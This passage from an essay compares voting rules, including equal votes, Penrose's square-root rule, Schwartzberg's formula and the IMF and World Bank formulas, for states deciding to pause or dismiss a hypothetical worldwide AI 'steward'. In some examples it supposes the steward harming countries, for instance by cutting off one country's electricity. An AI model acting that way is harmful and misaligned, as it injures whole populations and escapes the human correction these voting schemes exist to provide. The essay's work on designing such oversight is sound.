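One argument for equal votes applies to a steward but not to a lending bank. A bank's members contribute different sums and have different amounts to lose, whereas every state under a steward with worldwide authority gives up the final say over its own affairs. Small states would also be least able to resist if the steward went wrong. Lopez-Claros and colleagues point out that minorities can notice problems before the majority does, and a steward's mistakes might well appear first in a few small places.

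Giving each state one vote also means that governments do not have to agree on how to measure an economy or how often to update the figures, and none can gain votes by inflating its census. Equal votes protect against a possibility Forethought raises, that advanced AI will let a country multiply its population very quickly, for instance with digital citizens, and so take over any body that votes by population.

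Equal votes do not prevent every kind of manipulation, because states can still bargain over what counts as a state. The Soviet Union in effect began with three seats at the UN, since Ukraine and Belarus, then Soviet republics, had their own. Czechoslovakia's one vote became two when it split in 1993. It did not split for the votes, but control of a steward would be a much larger temptation. Freezing the list of members would remove that temptation but shut out any new country.

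The main objection in principle is that people, not states, matter morally, so it is unjust for a person's say to depend on which side of a border they live on. The strength of this objection depends on the steward's job. If the steward only checks that governments keep a treaty, its subjects are governments and equal votes look reasonable. If it runs health services or distributes income, its subjects are people, and it is hard to defend giving a Tuvaluan about 158,000 times an Indian's share of the vote.

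Large states' refusal is probably the bigger practical obstacle. Forethought expects that a global democratic arrangement would require the United States to give up too much power, and that pressing for one might lead it to build AGI alone. The United States has stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which would not agree to weighted voting. Large states might accept equal votes more readily for a pause than for new instructions, since a majority of small states could use new instructions to direct the steward's benefits to themselves.

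### Graded votes and the Binding Triad

Reformers have mostly wanted to change the Assembly's votes so that governments would trust it with the power to make law. Clark and the legal scholar Louis Sohn made the best-known early proposal in *World Peace through World Law*. They sorted countries into bands by population and gave each country in a band the same number of representatives. China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States would each have had 30 in a chamber of 568. The 12 largest countries, with 71% of the people in member states, would have had 44% of the members' seats. Clark and Sohn left out wealth because they thought counting it would require "uncertain and invidious distinctions".

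Bands are easy to understand, but they create large jumps in votes. Lopez-Claros and colleagues updated the scheme with a top band that starts at 300 million people and gives each country twice the votes of the band below. Indonesia has 288 million people and would reach the top band in about six years at its present growth rate. Its votes would then double after its population had grown by only 4%. A country just below a threshold would have a strong motive to overcount its people.

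Richard Hudson, who directed the Center for War/Peace Studies in New York, proposed keeping equal votes and adding two tests. Wikipedia's *Binding Triad* describes his plan, under which an Assembly resolution would bind all members if its supporters made up two-thirds of the membership and accounted for a majority of the world's population and a majority of contributions to the UN budget. A group of tiny states could not impose its will, but each added test would create a new way to block a resolution. The seven most populous states could block one on the population test, and the five largest contributors could do so on the budget test, based on the 2019–2021 assessments. Sixty-five small states could still block one on the membership test. In a correction vote, the triad would make a steward hard to dismiss, whether the dismissal was rash or justified.

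### Schwartzberg's formula

Schwartzberg combined the same three quantities in a single weight:

W = (P + C + M) / 3

P is a state's percentage of the members' total population, C is its percentage of the contributions paid to the UN budget, and M is an equal share for every member, currently 1/193, or 0.518%. He expected populous poor countries to favour P, rich countries C and small countries M. Because C counts only money already paid, a state that falls behind on its dues loses votes.

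The table applies the formula to one large state, two mid-sized states and one tiny state. The figures for population (2017) and assessed contributions (2019–2021) come from Lopez-Claros and colleagues and the annex to their book, *Voting Shares in a Reformed General Assembly*.

| State | P | C | M | W | Compared with one vote in 193 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.350% | 22.000% | 0.518% | 8.956% | 17 times as much |
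| Sweden | 0.134% | 0.906% | 0.518% | 0.519% | the same |
| Azerbaijan | 0.132% | 0.049% | 0.518% | 0.233% | less than half |
| Antigua and Barbuda | 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.518% | 0.174% | a third |

Sweden and Azerbaijan have almost the same population, but Sweden would get more than twice as many votes because it pays more. Nearly all of Antigua and Barbuda's weight would come from the share divided equally among states. An Antiguan would still have roughly 70 times the voting weight of an American, compared with about 3,700 times if every state had one vote.

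The weights change with the data, sometimes quickly. On the figures Schwartzberg used in 2004, the United States had a weight of 9.1% and China 7.7%. By 2019–2021, under the same formula, China had 10.3% and the United States 9.0%. A government that agreed to such a formula for correcting a steward would have to accept that a rival might overtake it within twenty years.

Lopez-Claros and colleagues have misgivings about the M term because it rewards states for splitting and treats citizens unequally, but they think it may be needed to win small states' support. Even with that term, the formula would have reduced the shares of 158 members in 2004 and increased those of 33. A change to the Charter needs the votes of two-thirds of the members, so at least 95 of those losing share would have had to agree. Schwartzberg argued that the 158 would be better off with 38% of the votes in an Assembly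 with real powers than with 83% in one without. He later suggested reducing the equal share in stages as more countries became democratic. According to Oughton's *Main Points of Professor Joseph Schwartzberg's Transforming the United Nations System*, the formula would become (2P + 2C + M)/5 after about fifteen years and (3P + 2C + M)/6 after another fifteen. A treaty on a steward would take away no existing votes, so its drafters might not need to offer small states as large an equal share.

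In his 2013 book, Schwartzberg added a population test to the weighted vote. Ordinary binding decisions would need two-thirds of the weighted votes, cast by states that together hold a majority of the world's people. The gravest decisions, which would surely include dismissing a steward, would need as much as 75% of the votes, cast by states that together hold two-thirds of the people. At present populations, India and China could together block any of the gravest decisions.

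By 2017 he had a plan that avoided amending the Charter. In World Federalist Movement – Canada's *Binding UNGA Decisions Without Charter Amendment* (2017), he proposed that the Assembly keep its two-thirds rule with equal votes and add population and weighted-voting requirements for binding resolutions. He reassured small states that they could still block whatever threatened their interests. This blocking power is the plan's weakness in a correction vote. Under the ordinary default, 65 states with less than 1% of humanity could keep a steward in place. If his formula replaced equal votes, those states would have about 12% of the weight, too little to block a two-thirds majority on their own.

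## Votes in proportion to population, and the square-root rule

If every state had one vote per inhabitant, the smallest states could no longer keep a steward in place against the wishes of almost everyone else. This formula would be fair to individuals if each delegation split its votes to match opinion at home. But delegations normally cast all their votes the same way, which gives the citizens of large states more influence than their numbers justify.

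### What a block vote hides

Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, illustrate the problem with three EU countries. In their example, Italians favour a proposal by 30 million to 29 million, all 43 million Spaniards oppose it, and most Maltese favour it. With votes in proportion to population, Italy casts all 59 million of its votes in favour and outvotes Spain. The proposal passes even though about 30 million people support it and 72 million oppose it.

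Their next example is a union of nine states, one with 80 million people and eight with 10 million each. If opinion is evenly divided everywhere, each small state is as likely to vote yes as no. The large state gets its way unless all eight small states oppose it, and the chance of that is 1 in 256. So it has nearly all the power with only half the votes. Its citizens don't share that power equally, because up to 40 million of them may be on the losing side at home, and the state's vote in the council doesn't reflect their views.

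### Penrose's derivation

Penrose worked out how much power each state should have for every citizen to have equal influence. He assumed that each delegate votes as the majority at home wishes and that citizens decide independently, as if tossing coins.

Take a state of N citizens, with N odd to avoid ties. One citizen decides the national result only if the others split exactly in half. Call the number of others 2j. They can vote in 2²ʲ equally likely ways, of which (2j)!/(j!)² are even splits, so

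chance of deciding the national result = (2j)! / ((j!)² × 2²ʲ)

With three citizens the chance is 1/2, and with five it is 3/8. For large numbers, Stirling's approximation replaces n! with √(2πn) × (n/e)ⁿ. The large powers cancel, which leaves 1/√(πj). Since j is about N/2, the chance is approximately

√(2/(πN))

If every citizen votes by coin toss, one person's vote decides the national result in about one election in 1,250 in a state of one million people, and about one in 12,500 in a state of 100 million. The larger state has 100 times the people, but each of them has a tenth of the influence at home, rather than a hundredth, because coin-toss elections in large electorates are usually close.

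To change the council's decision, a citizen must decide the national result and the state must also decide the vote in the council. The chance of both is

√(2/(πN)) × the state's raw Banzhaf index

This product is the same for citizens everywhere only if each state's index is proportional to the square root of its population. A state with 100 times the population of another should therefore have 10 times the power, and India should have about 400 times the power of Tuvalu.

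Petróczy and Csató quote Penrose's objection that proportional votes would give the spokesmen of large nations too much power "in relation to the numbers of their sponsors".

### The Jagiellonian Compromise

Penrose's rule says how much power each state should have, and a drafter still has to find weights that produce it. In 2004 Słomczyński and Życzkowski, of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, proposed a simple method. Each state's weight is the square root of its population, and the pass mark is

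½ × (1 + √(total population) / (sum of the states' square roots))

The press called the scheme the Jagiellonian Compromise because it gave the largest EU states more power than the Treaty of Nice did but less than the draft EU constitution would have.

Suppose a union has one state of 49 million people, three of 16 million and three of 1 million. Their weights are the square roots of their populations in millions: 7, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1, for a total of 22. The union's total population is 100 million, so the square root in the same units is 10. The pass mark is then ½ × (1 + 10/22), or 72.7%, which is 16 votes. The table compares this with a simple majority of 12 votes.

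| State | Share of votes | Normalised Banzhaf index, 12 votes to pass | Normalised Banzhaf index, 16 votes to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 million people | 31.8% | 42.9% | 34.9% |
| 16 million people (each) | 18.2% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| 1 million people (each) | 4.5% | 2.9% | 3.6% |

With a simple majority, the largest state's power far exceeds its weight. At 16 votes, power and weight nearly match, and the match becomes much closer with more members.

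*From a toy model to the double square root voting system* (Słomczyński and Życzkowski, 2007) explains why the formula's pass mark makes a state's power roughly proportional to its weight. In a large council, a plot of the number of coalitions with each vote total looks like a normal curve centred on half of the votes. A state is decisive when the other yes votes fall short of the pass mark by no more than that state's weight. Its power is therefore roughly the area under the curve in a strip next to the pass mark that is as wide as its weight. Where the curve is straight, a strip twice as wide has twice the area, so power is proportional to weight. Near its peak the curve bends downwards, which favours large states, and far from the peak it bends upwards, which favours small ones. The formula puts the pass mark one standard deviation from the centre, where the bend reverses and the curve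 is nearly straight.

For the 27 EU members in 2007, the formula gave a pass mark of about 61.6%, and it gives almost the same figure today, after Croatia joined and Britain left. For the 193 UN members, at 2026 populations, it gives about 55.5%. India would have about 4.6% of the votes, China 4.5% and the United States a little over 2%. In any large body, about 16% of all coalitions win at the formula's pass mark, slightly more than in today's EU Council.

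The formula matches weight to the Banzhaf index only. Życzkowski and Słomczyński found no similar best pass mark for the Shapley-Shubik index. Machover (2007), in *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers*, reports that any pass mark between about 55% and 69% would have worked almost as well for the EU. He considers the Jagiellonian figure close to ideal but advises supporters of the square-root rule not to insist on it, because most negotiators cannot follow the argument for the pass mark and may reject the weights along with it.

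### Poland's campaign of 2007

The square-root rule has been seriously tested in one negotiation between states. Sweden suggested a similar rule before the Nice conference of 2000, with a pass mark of 71.57%, but few governments supported it. In 2004 about 50 scientists backed the Jagiellonian Compromise in an open letter to EU governments, according to *Invariably Suboptimal* (2008).

The Nice rules gave Poland almost as many votes as Germany, which had twice as many people. The draft constitution would have replaced these weights with a double majority of states and population, but French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005. When governments began negotiating a replacement treaty, Poland asked to reopen the voting rule. Real Instituto Elcano's *Poland and voting in the Council* explains that the new Polish government thought the double majority broke the bargain on which Poland had joined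 the EU. The government proposed the square-root rule as a middle point between Nice and the constitution. The rule's inventors had admitted that it would significantly reduce Poland's power compared with Nice.

Before the Brussels summit of June 2007, Poland threatened to block the whole treaty. Prime Minister Jarosław Kaczyński said he would "die for the square root", as RFE/RL's *EU* (2007) reported. Poland's leaders also cited the country's losses in the Second World War as a reason to give it more votes. Nearly every other government sided with Germany, and the journalist Simon Taylor reported that even the Czech Republic, which was willing to reopen the rule, did not endorse the square root.

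German Chancellor Angela Merkel threatened to go ahead without Poland, and after all-night talks Poland accepted the double majority in exchange for a delay. The new rule would start in 2014 and come fully into force three years later, according to DW's *Compromise* (2007). The Irish Times' *Mixed reaction to Polish tactics and results* reports that Kaczyński said the square root would have been better for Poland but that the delay was "even better". His claim is plausible, since the delay let Poland keep the Nice weights for years.

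The square-root rule had few supporters, partly because large states do better with votes by population and very small ones do better with one vote each. Machover calculated that countries of about 11 million people, such as Greece, Portugal and Belgium, would have gained most from choosing the square-root rule over the double majority, but no coalition of middle-sized states formed to demand it.

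The same calculation for the UN shows which states might support a square-root formula for a steward. Roughly 50 states with between about 19 million and 99 million people, including Iran, Germany, Kenya and Argentina, would get a larger share of the votes than under either equal or proportional votes. The other 140 or so would each prefer either equal or proportional votes. The 16 largest, which have about two thirds of the world's people, would prefer proportional votes.

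### Weights that maximise welfare

Penrose wanted citizens to have equal influence. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, look instead for the rule that gives the citizens of the whole union the highest expected total benefit. They conclude that a state's weight should equal the expected margin among its citizens, given how its representative voted. If 62% of the people in a state want a change and 38% do not, the state gains from the change in proportion to the difference, 24% of its population.

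If each of a state's N citizens votes by coin toss, the expected margin between the two sides is about √(2N/π). That is about 800 votes for a million citizens and 8,000 for 100 million, so the weights should again be proportional to the square root of population. But if everyone in a state agrees, the margin is the whole population, and the weights should be proportional to it.

Barberà and Jackson's smallest example has three countries with one, one and three citizens, who all decide independently. If votes are proportional to population, the third country decides everything. If each citizen gains 1 when the union chooses what they want and loses 1 when it does not, the expected total is 1.5 with proportional votes and 1.75 with one vote per country. The third country's expected margin is 1.5 people, less than the other two countries' combined margin of 2 when they agree, so it should not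 be able to overrule them both.

Real citizens' votes fall somewhere between independent coin tosses and complete agreement. Barberà and Jackson model this by dividing each population into blocks, such as farmers or union members, whose members all think alike. If blocks are the same size everywhere, large countries have more of them and the best weights are close to the square roots of population. If every country has the same number of blocks, the blocks grow with the country and the best weights are proportional to population. The Nice weights closely fit the first version with blocks of a million people, and the population weights in the draft constitution fit the second exactly. The quarrel between Poland and Germany therefore depended partly on how opinion divides within countries, a factual question nobody had settled. Barberà and Jackson suspect that the truth lies in between, since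 Malta surely has more than one block but fewer than Germany.

Maximising total benefit can treat people unequally. In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, two countries have one block each and the third has five, and the rule that maximises total benefit amounts to one vote per country. If the third country grows to seven blocks, the best rule lets it decide everything, however the other two vote.

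In the same theory, if stopping an unwanted change matters g times as much to people as getting a wanted one, the best pass mark is g/(g + 1) of the votes, or two thirds when g is 2. For a steward, leaving a bad one in office might be the worse mistake. If that were twice as bad as dismissing a good one, g would be ½ and a third of the votes should be enough to dismiss.

### When citizens of one state think alike

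Penrose, like Barberà and Jackson, assumes a yes-or-no question. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, study choices along a scale, such as how strict a regulation should be. Each delegate takes the position of the middle voter at home, and the council adopts the position that beats every other in a weighted majority vote. A citizen's chance of being the middle voter in a state of N people is 1/N, so people in a large state start with a bigger disadvantage than in Penrose's model. But if citizens think independently, the middle voter of a large state is nearly always close to the centre of opinion across the union, where decisions are made. That advantage grows with the square root of population and cancels part of the disadvantage, which again leaves weights proportional to the square root.

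Even a tiny shared influence on voters' opinions can undermine the square-root rule. If a common history or economy, for example, shifts the opinions of everyone in a state by the same amount, the middle voter of a large state is no more likely to be near the union's centre than the middle voter of a small one, so equal influence requires weights proportional to population. In a state of 10 million people, the shared part of opinion outweighs the chance differences between individuals once its variance exceeds about 0.16 millionths of the variance among individuals. Kurz and colleagues ran simulations with EU and US populations in which that ratio never exceeded about 12 millionths, and the best weights still moved close to proportional. They do not recommend a rule for the EU, but they warn that assuming voters' opinions are independent requires a special reason.

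The American election results that Gelman and colleagues used against the coin-toss model also support moving from the square root toward proportional votes, though by less. If margins shrank with size as slowly in every country as in those elections, a state with 100 times the population of another would need nearly 50 times its power to give citizens of both equal influence, compared with 10 times under the square-root rule and 100 times under proportional votes.

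Życzkowski and Słomczyński accept that real opinions are correlated, but argue that the correlations vary by issue and over time, so nobody can build them into a lasting rule and it is reasonable to design for the ideal case of no correlation. This is a weak reason for choosing zero, because correlation among the people of one country is nearly always positive. Uncertainty about its size would justify a formula somewhere between the square root and proportionality.

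### The square root in a correction vote

The case for square-root weights depends on disagreement within states, and a vote to dismiss a steward may produce little of it. If the steward had cut off one country's electricity and enriched its neighbour, almost everyone in the first country would want it gone, and almost everyone in the neighbour might want it to stay. A block vote would then represent each country accurately. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) summarises earlier work on states whose people all agree, which found proportional weights best for total welfare and equal weights best for equality between citizens. Neither aim supports square-root weights, so the more uniform opinion is within states, the harder it is to justify them as anything but a political compromise.

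Votes on new instructions may divide people differently. Whether a steward should tax inheritance or restrict animal farming would split opinion about evenly within most countries, which makes the case for square-root weights stronger. Kurz and colleagues suggest that a union could use different weights for different subjects, with square roots for matters such as competition policy and proportional votes for farming or fishing, where countries' interests differ. A steward's treaty could similarly use one set of weights for motions to pause or dismiss the steward and another for motions to change its instructions. It should define the two kinds of motion by their form, because states would fight over any definition based on subject.

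Opinion may also be correlated across borders, and none of the weighting theories handles this well. Barberà and Jackson's result requires preferences in one country to be independent of those in another. Without that condition, the best rule is no longer a weighted vote, since each country's vote would also carry information about what people elsewhere want. A steward that harmed a whole region would create this kind of correlation.

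Penrose's calculation fails for citizens whose government does not answer to voters. They have no chance of deciding its vote, so no weight can give them equal influence. Population weights would give the ruler votes on behalf of people who had no say in how those votes were cast. In Barberà and Jackson's theory, a large country whose dictator votes without regard to what the people want deserves less weight than a small country with a responsive government.

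In that theory, it matters whether the vote tracks what people want, not how the government came to power. A dictator and the dictator's subjects would probably agree about a steward that had cut off their electricity. They would disagree if the steward's job included protecting people from their own governments, and the dictator could then use the whole population's votes to dismiss it. A treaty could hardly solve this by grading regimes, since the governments being graded would have to sign it. It could limit the damage by making a steward harder to dismiss than to pause.

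Another solution is to let each country split its votes. If a country held a referendum on a correction and its delegation divided its votes according to the result, the losing side's votes would still count, and weights proportional to population would be fair without a square root. This would come close to a single worldwide referendum. It would be useless where the government controls the count. It would also be slow, so it suits a scheduled decision on renewing the steward's mandate better than an emergency pause.

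### Who counts as population

Any formula based on population needs a rule about whom to count. The EU updates its figures each January, using the data its statistical office holds on the previous 30 September, as the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) sets out. That office counts people who usually live in a country, whatever their nationality. For votes in 2025, the EU counted 451,028,881 people, 18.49% of them in Germany, according to Agence Europe's *Updating of EU Member States' population figures for calculating qualified majority voting* (2024). Square-root weights would have given Germany about 10% of the votes.

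The choice between counting residents and counting citizens matters little for most countries but a great deal for a few, such as Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners. Counting residents would give those governments votes for migrant workers who have no say in what the governments do. Counting citizens would give those votes to the workers' home countries, which may not let them vote from abroad. It would also leave out stateless people and count dual nationals twice.

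Whether children count affects far more states. Over half of Niger's people are under 18, compared with about one in seven in Japan. Counting only adults would nearly double Japan's votes relative to Niger's under proportional weights, but would raise them by about 40% under the square-root rule, which reduces the effect of every such choice.

The theories also differ on whom to count. Penrose's N is the size of the electorate, whose votes decide the government's position, and he wrote that "every responsible human being" should have equal power in a world assembly. Barberà and Jackson add up benefits to everyone the decision affects, which would include children and foreign residents. Because a steward with worldwide authority would govern people who cannot vote as much as those who can, counting all residents seems better, even though it gives some governments votes for people they do not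 represent.

Whichever group the treaty chooses, it must also name the source of the numbers. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has over 100 million people by UN estimates, but it held no census for four decades after the one in 1984. Its votes would depend on demographers' estimates, and those demographers should not work for any government that votes.

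## Votes in proportion to economic weight: the IMF and the World Bank

Economies are harder to measure than populations, and every way of measuring them favours some governments over others. The IMF and the World Bank have based most of their votes on economic size since 1944. The economist who wrote their first formula knew in advance what results it had to produce.

### Mikesell's formula

In April 1943 Harry Dexter White, the chief international economist at the US Treasury, asked Raymond Mikesell, a member of his staff, to write a formula for the IMF's quotas. White wanted the formula to use each country's gold and dollar holdings, national income and foreign trade. He let Mikesell choose the weights but specified the results. He wanted the United States to get about $2.9 billion, Britain and its colonies about half as much, the Soviet Union slightly less than Britain, and China somewhat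 less still, with the quotas totaling about $10 billion. President Roosevelt and the secretary of state had already agreed on this ranking, which put the main wartime allies first. Mikesell described the episode in a 1994 memoir, *The Bretton Woods Debates*, which Buira (2024) quotes in *The Governance of the International Monetary Fund*.

Mikesell's formula was

quota = (2% of national income + 5% of gold and dollar holdings + 10% of average imports + 10% of the largest variation in exports) × (1 + average exports ÷ national income)

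A country with a national income of $10 billion, reserves of $1 billion, imports and exports of $1 billion each, and a maximum variation in exports of $500 million would have a quota of $440 million. The first bracket gives $400 million, and the second raises it by a tenth.

Mikesell could adjust the weights to reach White's figures. More weight on income and reserves raised the American quota relative to the others, and more weight on trade raised the British one. He also admitted to "a certain amount of freedom" in the estimates. When the quota committee at Bretton Woods asked how he had arrived at the numbers, he talked for twenty minutes about the factors involved without revealing the formula. He thought the delegates could tell that the process was "more political than scientific". The conference settled on $2.75 billion for the United States, $1.3 billion for Britain, $1.2 billion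 for the Soviet Union and $550 million for China. This was the order White wanted, although China ended up much further behind than he had intended.

A formula with several adjustable weights can reproduce almost any ranking that negotiators have already agreed on. A drafter who proposes one for a correction vote should expect each government to work out its own share first and choose its principles afterwards. A fitted formula can still be useful, because it can extend a bargain to countries that took no part in it. Mikesell thought his formula lasted largely because the IMF wanted to treat new members on the same terms as the founders. He called it his "claim to infamy" in a later book, excerpted in Economist's View's *An Insider's View of the Bretton Woods Negotiations* (2006).

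The IMF later added four more formulas and used its discretion in choosing among the results. It also set some quotas by political agreement. In one review, Germany and Japan received equal quotas although Japan's economy was twice the size of Germany's. After China regained Hong Kong, its new quota matched Canada's exactly. Buira notes that Belgium's quota in 1999 was 52% larger than Brazil's.

### The formula of 2008

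In 2008 the IMF replaced the five formulas with one. Each ingredient is a member's share of the world total:

combined share = 0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves

The IMF then raises each member's combined share to the power 0.95 and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives each member's calculated quota share.

GDP (gross domestic product) is the value of everything an economy produces, here averaged over three years. Openness is the total of a country's payments to and receipts from other countries for goods, services and income. Variability measures how far those receipts and the country's net capital flows fluctuate around their trend, as a sign of how badly the country might need a loan. Reserves are the foreign currency, gold and similar assets the government holds.

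Suppose a country has 10% of world GDP, 8% of openness, 6% of variability and 12% of reserves. Its combined share is 5 + 2.4 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 8.9%, which is 89 times that of a small member with 0.1%. The IMF then raises each combined share to the power of 0.95, which it calls compression, and this reduces the ratio to about 71.

The square-root rule uses a power of 0.5, a much stronger compression that would reduce the same ratio to about 9. Any power below 1 rewards a state for splitting in two. Two equal halves would together get about 3.5% more than the original state at a power of 0.95, and 41% more with a square root. The G20's *IMF Quota Share Realignment* (2024), a note from Brazil's presidency of that group of large economies, points out that stronger compression would help every member with less than an equal share, which is now about 0.52%. The note reports little support for reopening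 the compromise.

Governments have disputed every part of the formula. Goods and services that do not cross borders, such as haircuts and housing, are cheaper in poor countries, so converting GDP at market exchange rates makes poor economies look smaller than they are. Purchasing power parity (PPP) corrects for this by valuing output at common prices, and it gives a larger GDP than market rates do for 142 of 190 IMF members, according to *A Challenging Imperative* (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025). Rich countries prefer market rates, which they say better reflect a country's weight in international finance. The IMF uses a blend of 60% market-rate GDP and 40% PPP GDP, a ratio set by bargaining.

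Openness favours small rich countries with a lot of cross-border business. It counts gross flows, so a component that crosses several borders is counted each time. Strictly applying the formula would raise Luxembourg's quota share by 0.41 percentage points and Indonesia's by 0.37, although Indonesia has more than 400 times as many people. Variability is meant to indicate which members might need a loan, but by 2013 the IMF's members had concluded that it did this poorly and largely duplicated openness. They could not agree on where to move its weight.

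Under the four principles the IMF adopted, the formula should be simple and transparent, fit the several uses of quotas, rely on good data, and "produce results that are broadly acceptable to the membership". The last principle is close to Mikesell's instructions, except that the results now have to satisfy the membership as a whole.

### Basic votes

The IMF's founders gave every member 250 basic votes, to symbolize the legal equality of states, plus one vote for each $100,000 of quota (now 100,000 special drawing rights, or SDRs, the IMF's own reserve asset). Because the number of basic votes was fixed, each increase in quotas reduced their share of the total. A member with a quota of 10 million SDRs had 100 quota votes, so basic votes were over 70% of its total. If all quotas rose tenfold, it would have 1,000 quota votes, and the basic share would fall to 20%. Basic votes' share of all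 IMF votes was 11.3% at the start, rose to about 16% in the late 1950s as new members joined, and had fallen to 2% before the 2008 reform.

The reform fixed basic votes at 5.502% of the total, so they now grow along with quotas. With 190 members, each gets an equal slice of about 0.029%, and

vote share = 0.945 × quota share + 0.029 percentage points

Basic votes raise Namibia's share from 0.04% of quotas to 0.07% of votes and lower the United States' share from 17.4% to 16.5%. They help the smallest members most but still leave them with very little. A drafter who wants to guarantee small states a minimum vote should set it as a percentage of total votes, since a fixed number loses weight whenever the other votes grow.

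### What members hold now

The formula guides negotiations, but political agreements set members' actual quotas. On average, the IMF has distributed about 70% of each increase in proportion to existing quotas, which changes nobody's share. The rest has followed the formula or special deals. Even a large increase distributed entirely by the formula would correct shares slowly, because the formula applies only to the new quotas. If such an increase raised total quotas by 50%, each country would close a third of the gap between its actual and calculated shares.

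The IMF figures below come from Colodenco and colleagues, except India's, which are the IMF's own. The World Bank figures come from the Bank's *United States* (2026) and *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries*, except China's, which is converted from its share of the Bank's capital as given in the Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank*.

| Country | Actual IMF quota share | Share by the 2008 formula | IMF votes | World Bank votes |
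|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.4% | 14.8% | 16.5% | 16.05% |
| Japan | 6.5% | 4.3% | 6.1% | 6.9% |
| China | 6.4% | 14.6% | 6.1% | about 5.7% |
| India | 2.75% | 3.6% | 2.6% | about 3% |

China has by far the largest gap between its share of the world economy and its share of IMF votes. It has over 18% of world GDP by PPP, about five times Japan's share, but slightly fewer IMF votes than Japan. Closing all the gaps at once would take the United States below the 15% of votes it needs to block the IMF's most important decisions, which require 85%.

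Following the formula would reduce the poorest members' share of quotas. The 48 members with the lowest income per head now have 3.4% of quotas (about 4.6% of votes, once basic votes are included), and their quota share would fall to 2.9%. Sub-Saharan Africa's share would fall from 3.5% to 2.7%. Germany's present quota is as large as all of Africa's combined.

### The World Bank's Dynamic Formula

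The World Bank's main lending arm gives each member one vote per share of its capital, plus basic votes that make up 5.55% of the total. It uses its Dynamic Formula to judge whether members hold the right number of shares. The formula gives 80% of the weight to GDP, again a blend of market and PPP figures, and 20% to contributions to the International Development Association (IDA), the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. A country with 10% of total GDP and 5% of IDA contributions would have a share of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9% before the formula's compression step.

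On this measure 45 of the Bank's 189 members hold too few shares and 144 hold too many, according to the Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026). The members have not agreed to act on this. *The World Bank shareholding review reform or ritual* (2025), by the Bretton Woods Project, which campaigns for reform of both institutions, lists the United States among the under-represented countries, along with China, India and Britain. By the IMF's formula the United States is the most over-represented country. The results differ because the IMF's formula counts openness, which the Bank's leaves out, and the United States trades little for its size. Anyone who uses a formula to defend a vote share should therefore have to justify the choice of formula.

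The 25 countries that the World Bank classes as low-income have about 9% of the world's people and 2% of the Bank's votes. Their basic votes account for over a third of that 2%. In a simulation by Bank staff, raising basic votes from 5.55% to 8% of the total increased these countries' share to only about 2.3%.

### American power beyond its votes

Leech (2002), in *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*, calculated Banzhaf indices from the members' votes in 1999. He found that the United States, with 17% of the votes, had a considerably larger share of the power over ordinary decisions, which need a simple majority. He called the excess an "invisible weighting" and recommended resetting the weights until each member's power matched its contribution.

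The same method applied to current votes gives the United States about 24% of the power, with 16.5% of the votes. The other members hold 83.5% of the votes. If each voted by tossing a coin, their yes votes would average about 42% of the total and usually fall within 7 points of that. The American vote would decide the result whenever the others' yes votes totaled between 33.5% and 50%, which would happen about three times in four. Japan's vote would decide about one time in six. The United States has 2.7 times Japan's votes but more than four times its chance of deciding the outcome. To bring American power down to 16.5%, the IMF would have to cut the American share of votes to roughly 13%.

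The United States has a larger share of power than of votes, in large part because no other member is nearly as large. If votes followed the 2008 formula exactly, the United States would have 14.0% and China 13.8%, and each could often cancel the other's vote. The American share of power would then be between 13% and 14%, close to its share of votes. The United States would lose about 2.5 points of votes and 10 points of power, so negotiators who argued only about votes would overlook most of the change.

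A country's share of the votes and its voting power can even change in opposite directions. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* cites a 1980 study in which Jacob Dreyer and Andrew Schotter found that a proposed amendment to the IMF's founding agreement would have given 38 countries a smaller share of the votes but more power on the Banzhaf index. This is possible in any weighted voting system with seven or more members.

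These calculations leave out blocs. Advanced economies hold about 60% of the votes, so if they all agree, they can carry any ordinary decision however other members vote. They would have the same control over ordinary motions to correct an AI steward if those votes used the same weights.

### Should contributors control the steward?

The usual justification for these votes is that members put money at risk. Leech describes control by the creditor nations, which provide the resources, as a fundamental part of the IMF's design. Lenders want their money back, and a board dominated by borrowers might lend too easily. Linking votes to payments also makes governments think before claiming more votes. At Bretton Woods, countries generally wanted large IMF quotas, which came with rights to borrow, but several tried to keep their World Bank subscriptions small because those brought costs and no such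 rights.

Mikesell's account weakens this justification. White's ranking came first, and the payments followed from it. The United States contributed the most money, but the order of the other powers reflected a wartime alliance at least as much as their ability to pay. Contributions also stopped measuring each member's stake. Buira describes the early IMF as a credit cooperative whose members all expected to borrow occasionally. From the late 1970s until the 2008 financial crisis, no industrial country borrowed, so one group of countries set the conditions and another had to meet them. A steward could produce the same division if a few states paid for it and the rest lived under its decisions.

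It is also unclear what a state would contribute to a steward. Money would be the closest parallel to the IMF and the World Bank, and the easiest contribution to count. But a steward capable of running much of the world economy might soon cover its own costs, and votes would then depend on payments it no longer needed.

If votes were in proportion to the computing power each state contributed, meaning the data centres and electricity on which the steward runs, a few countries would hold nearly all of them. This would make the hosts more likely to respect the result of a vote. But it would also give formal control to the states that need it least, because, unlike other states, they could already stop the steward by cutting off its power. Counting the supply of chips has a further problem, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and is not a member of the UN or the IMF.

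Exposure to harm is the most morally defensible equivalent of money at risk, because it would give the most say in correcting a bad steward to the people who could lose most from it. But it would be very hard to measure in advance. The IMF's variability term was meant to measure a much simpler kind of exposure, to shocks in trade and finance, and it mainly favoured small and medium-sized rich countries. If the steward could endanger everyone's life, each person's exposure would be roughly equal, so allocating votes by exposure would be much the same as allocating them by population.

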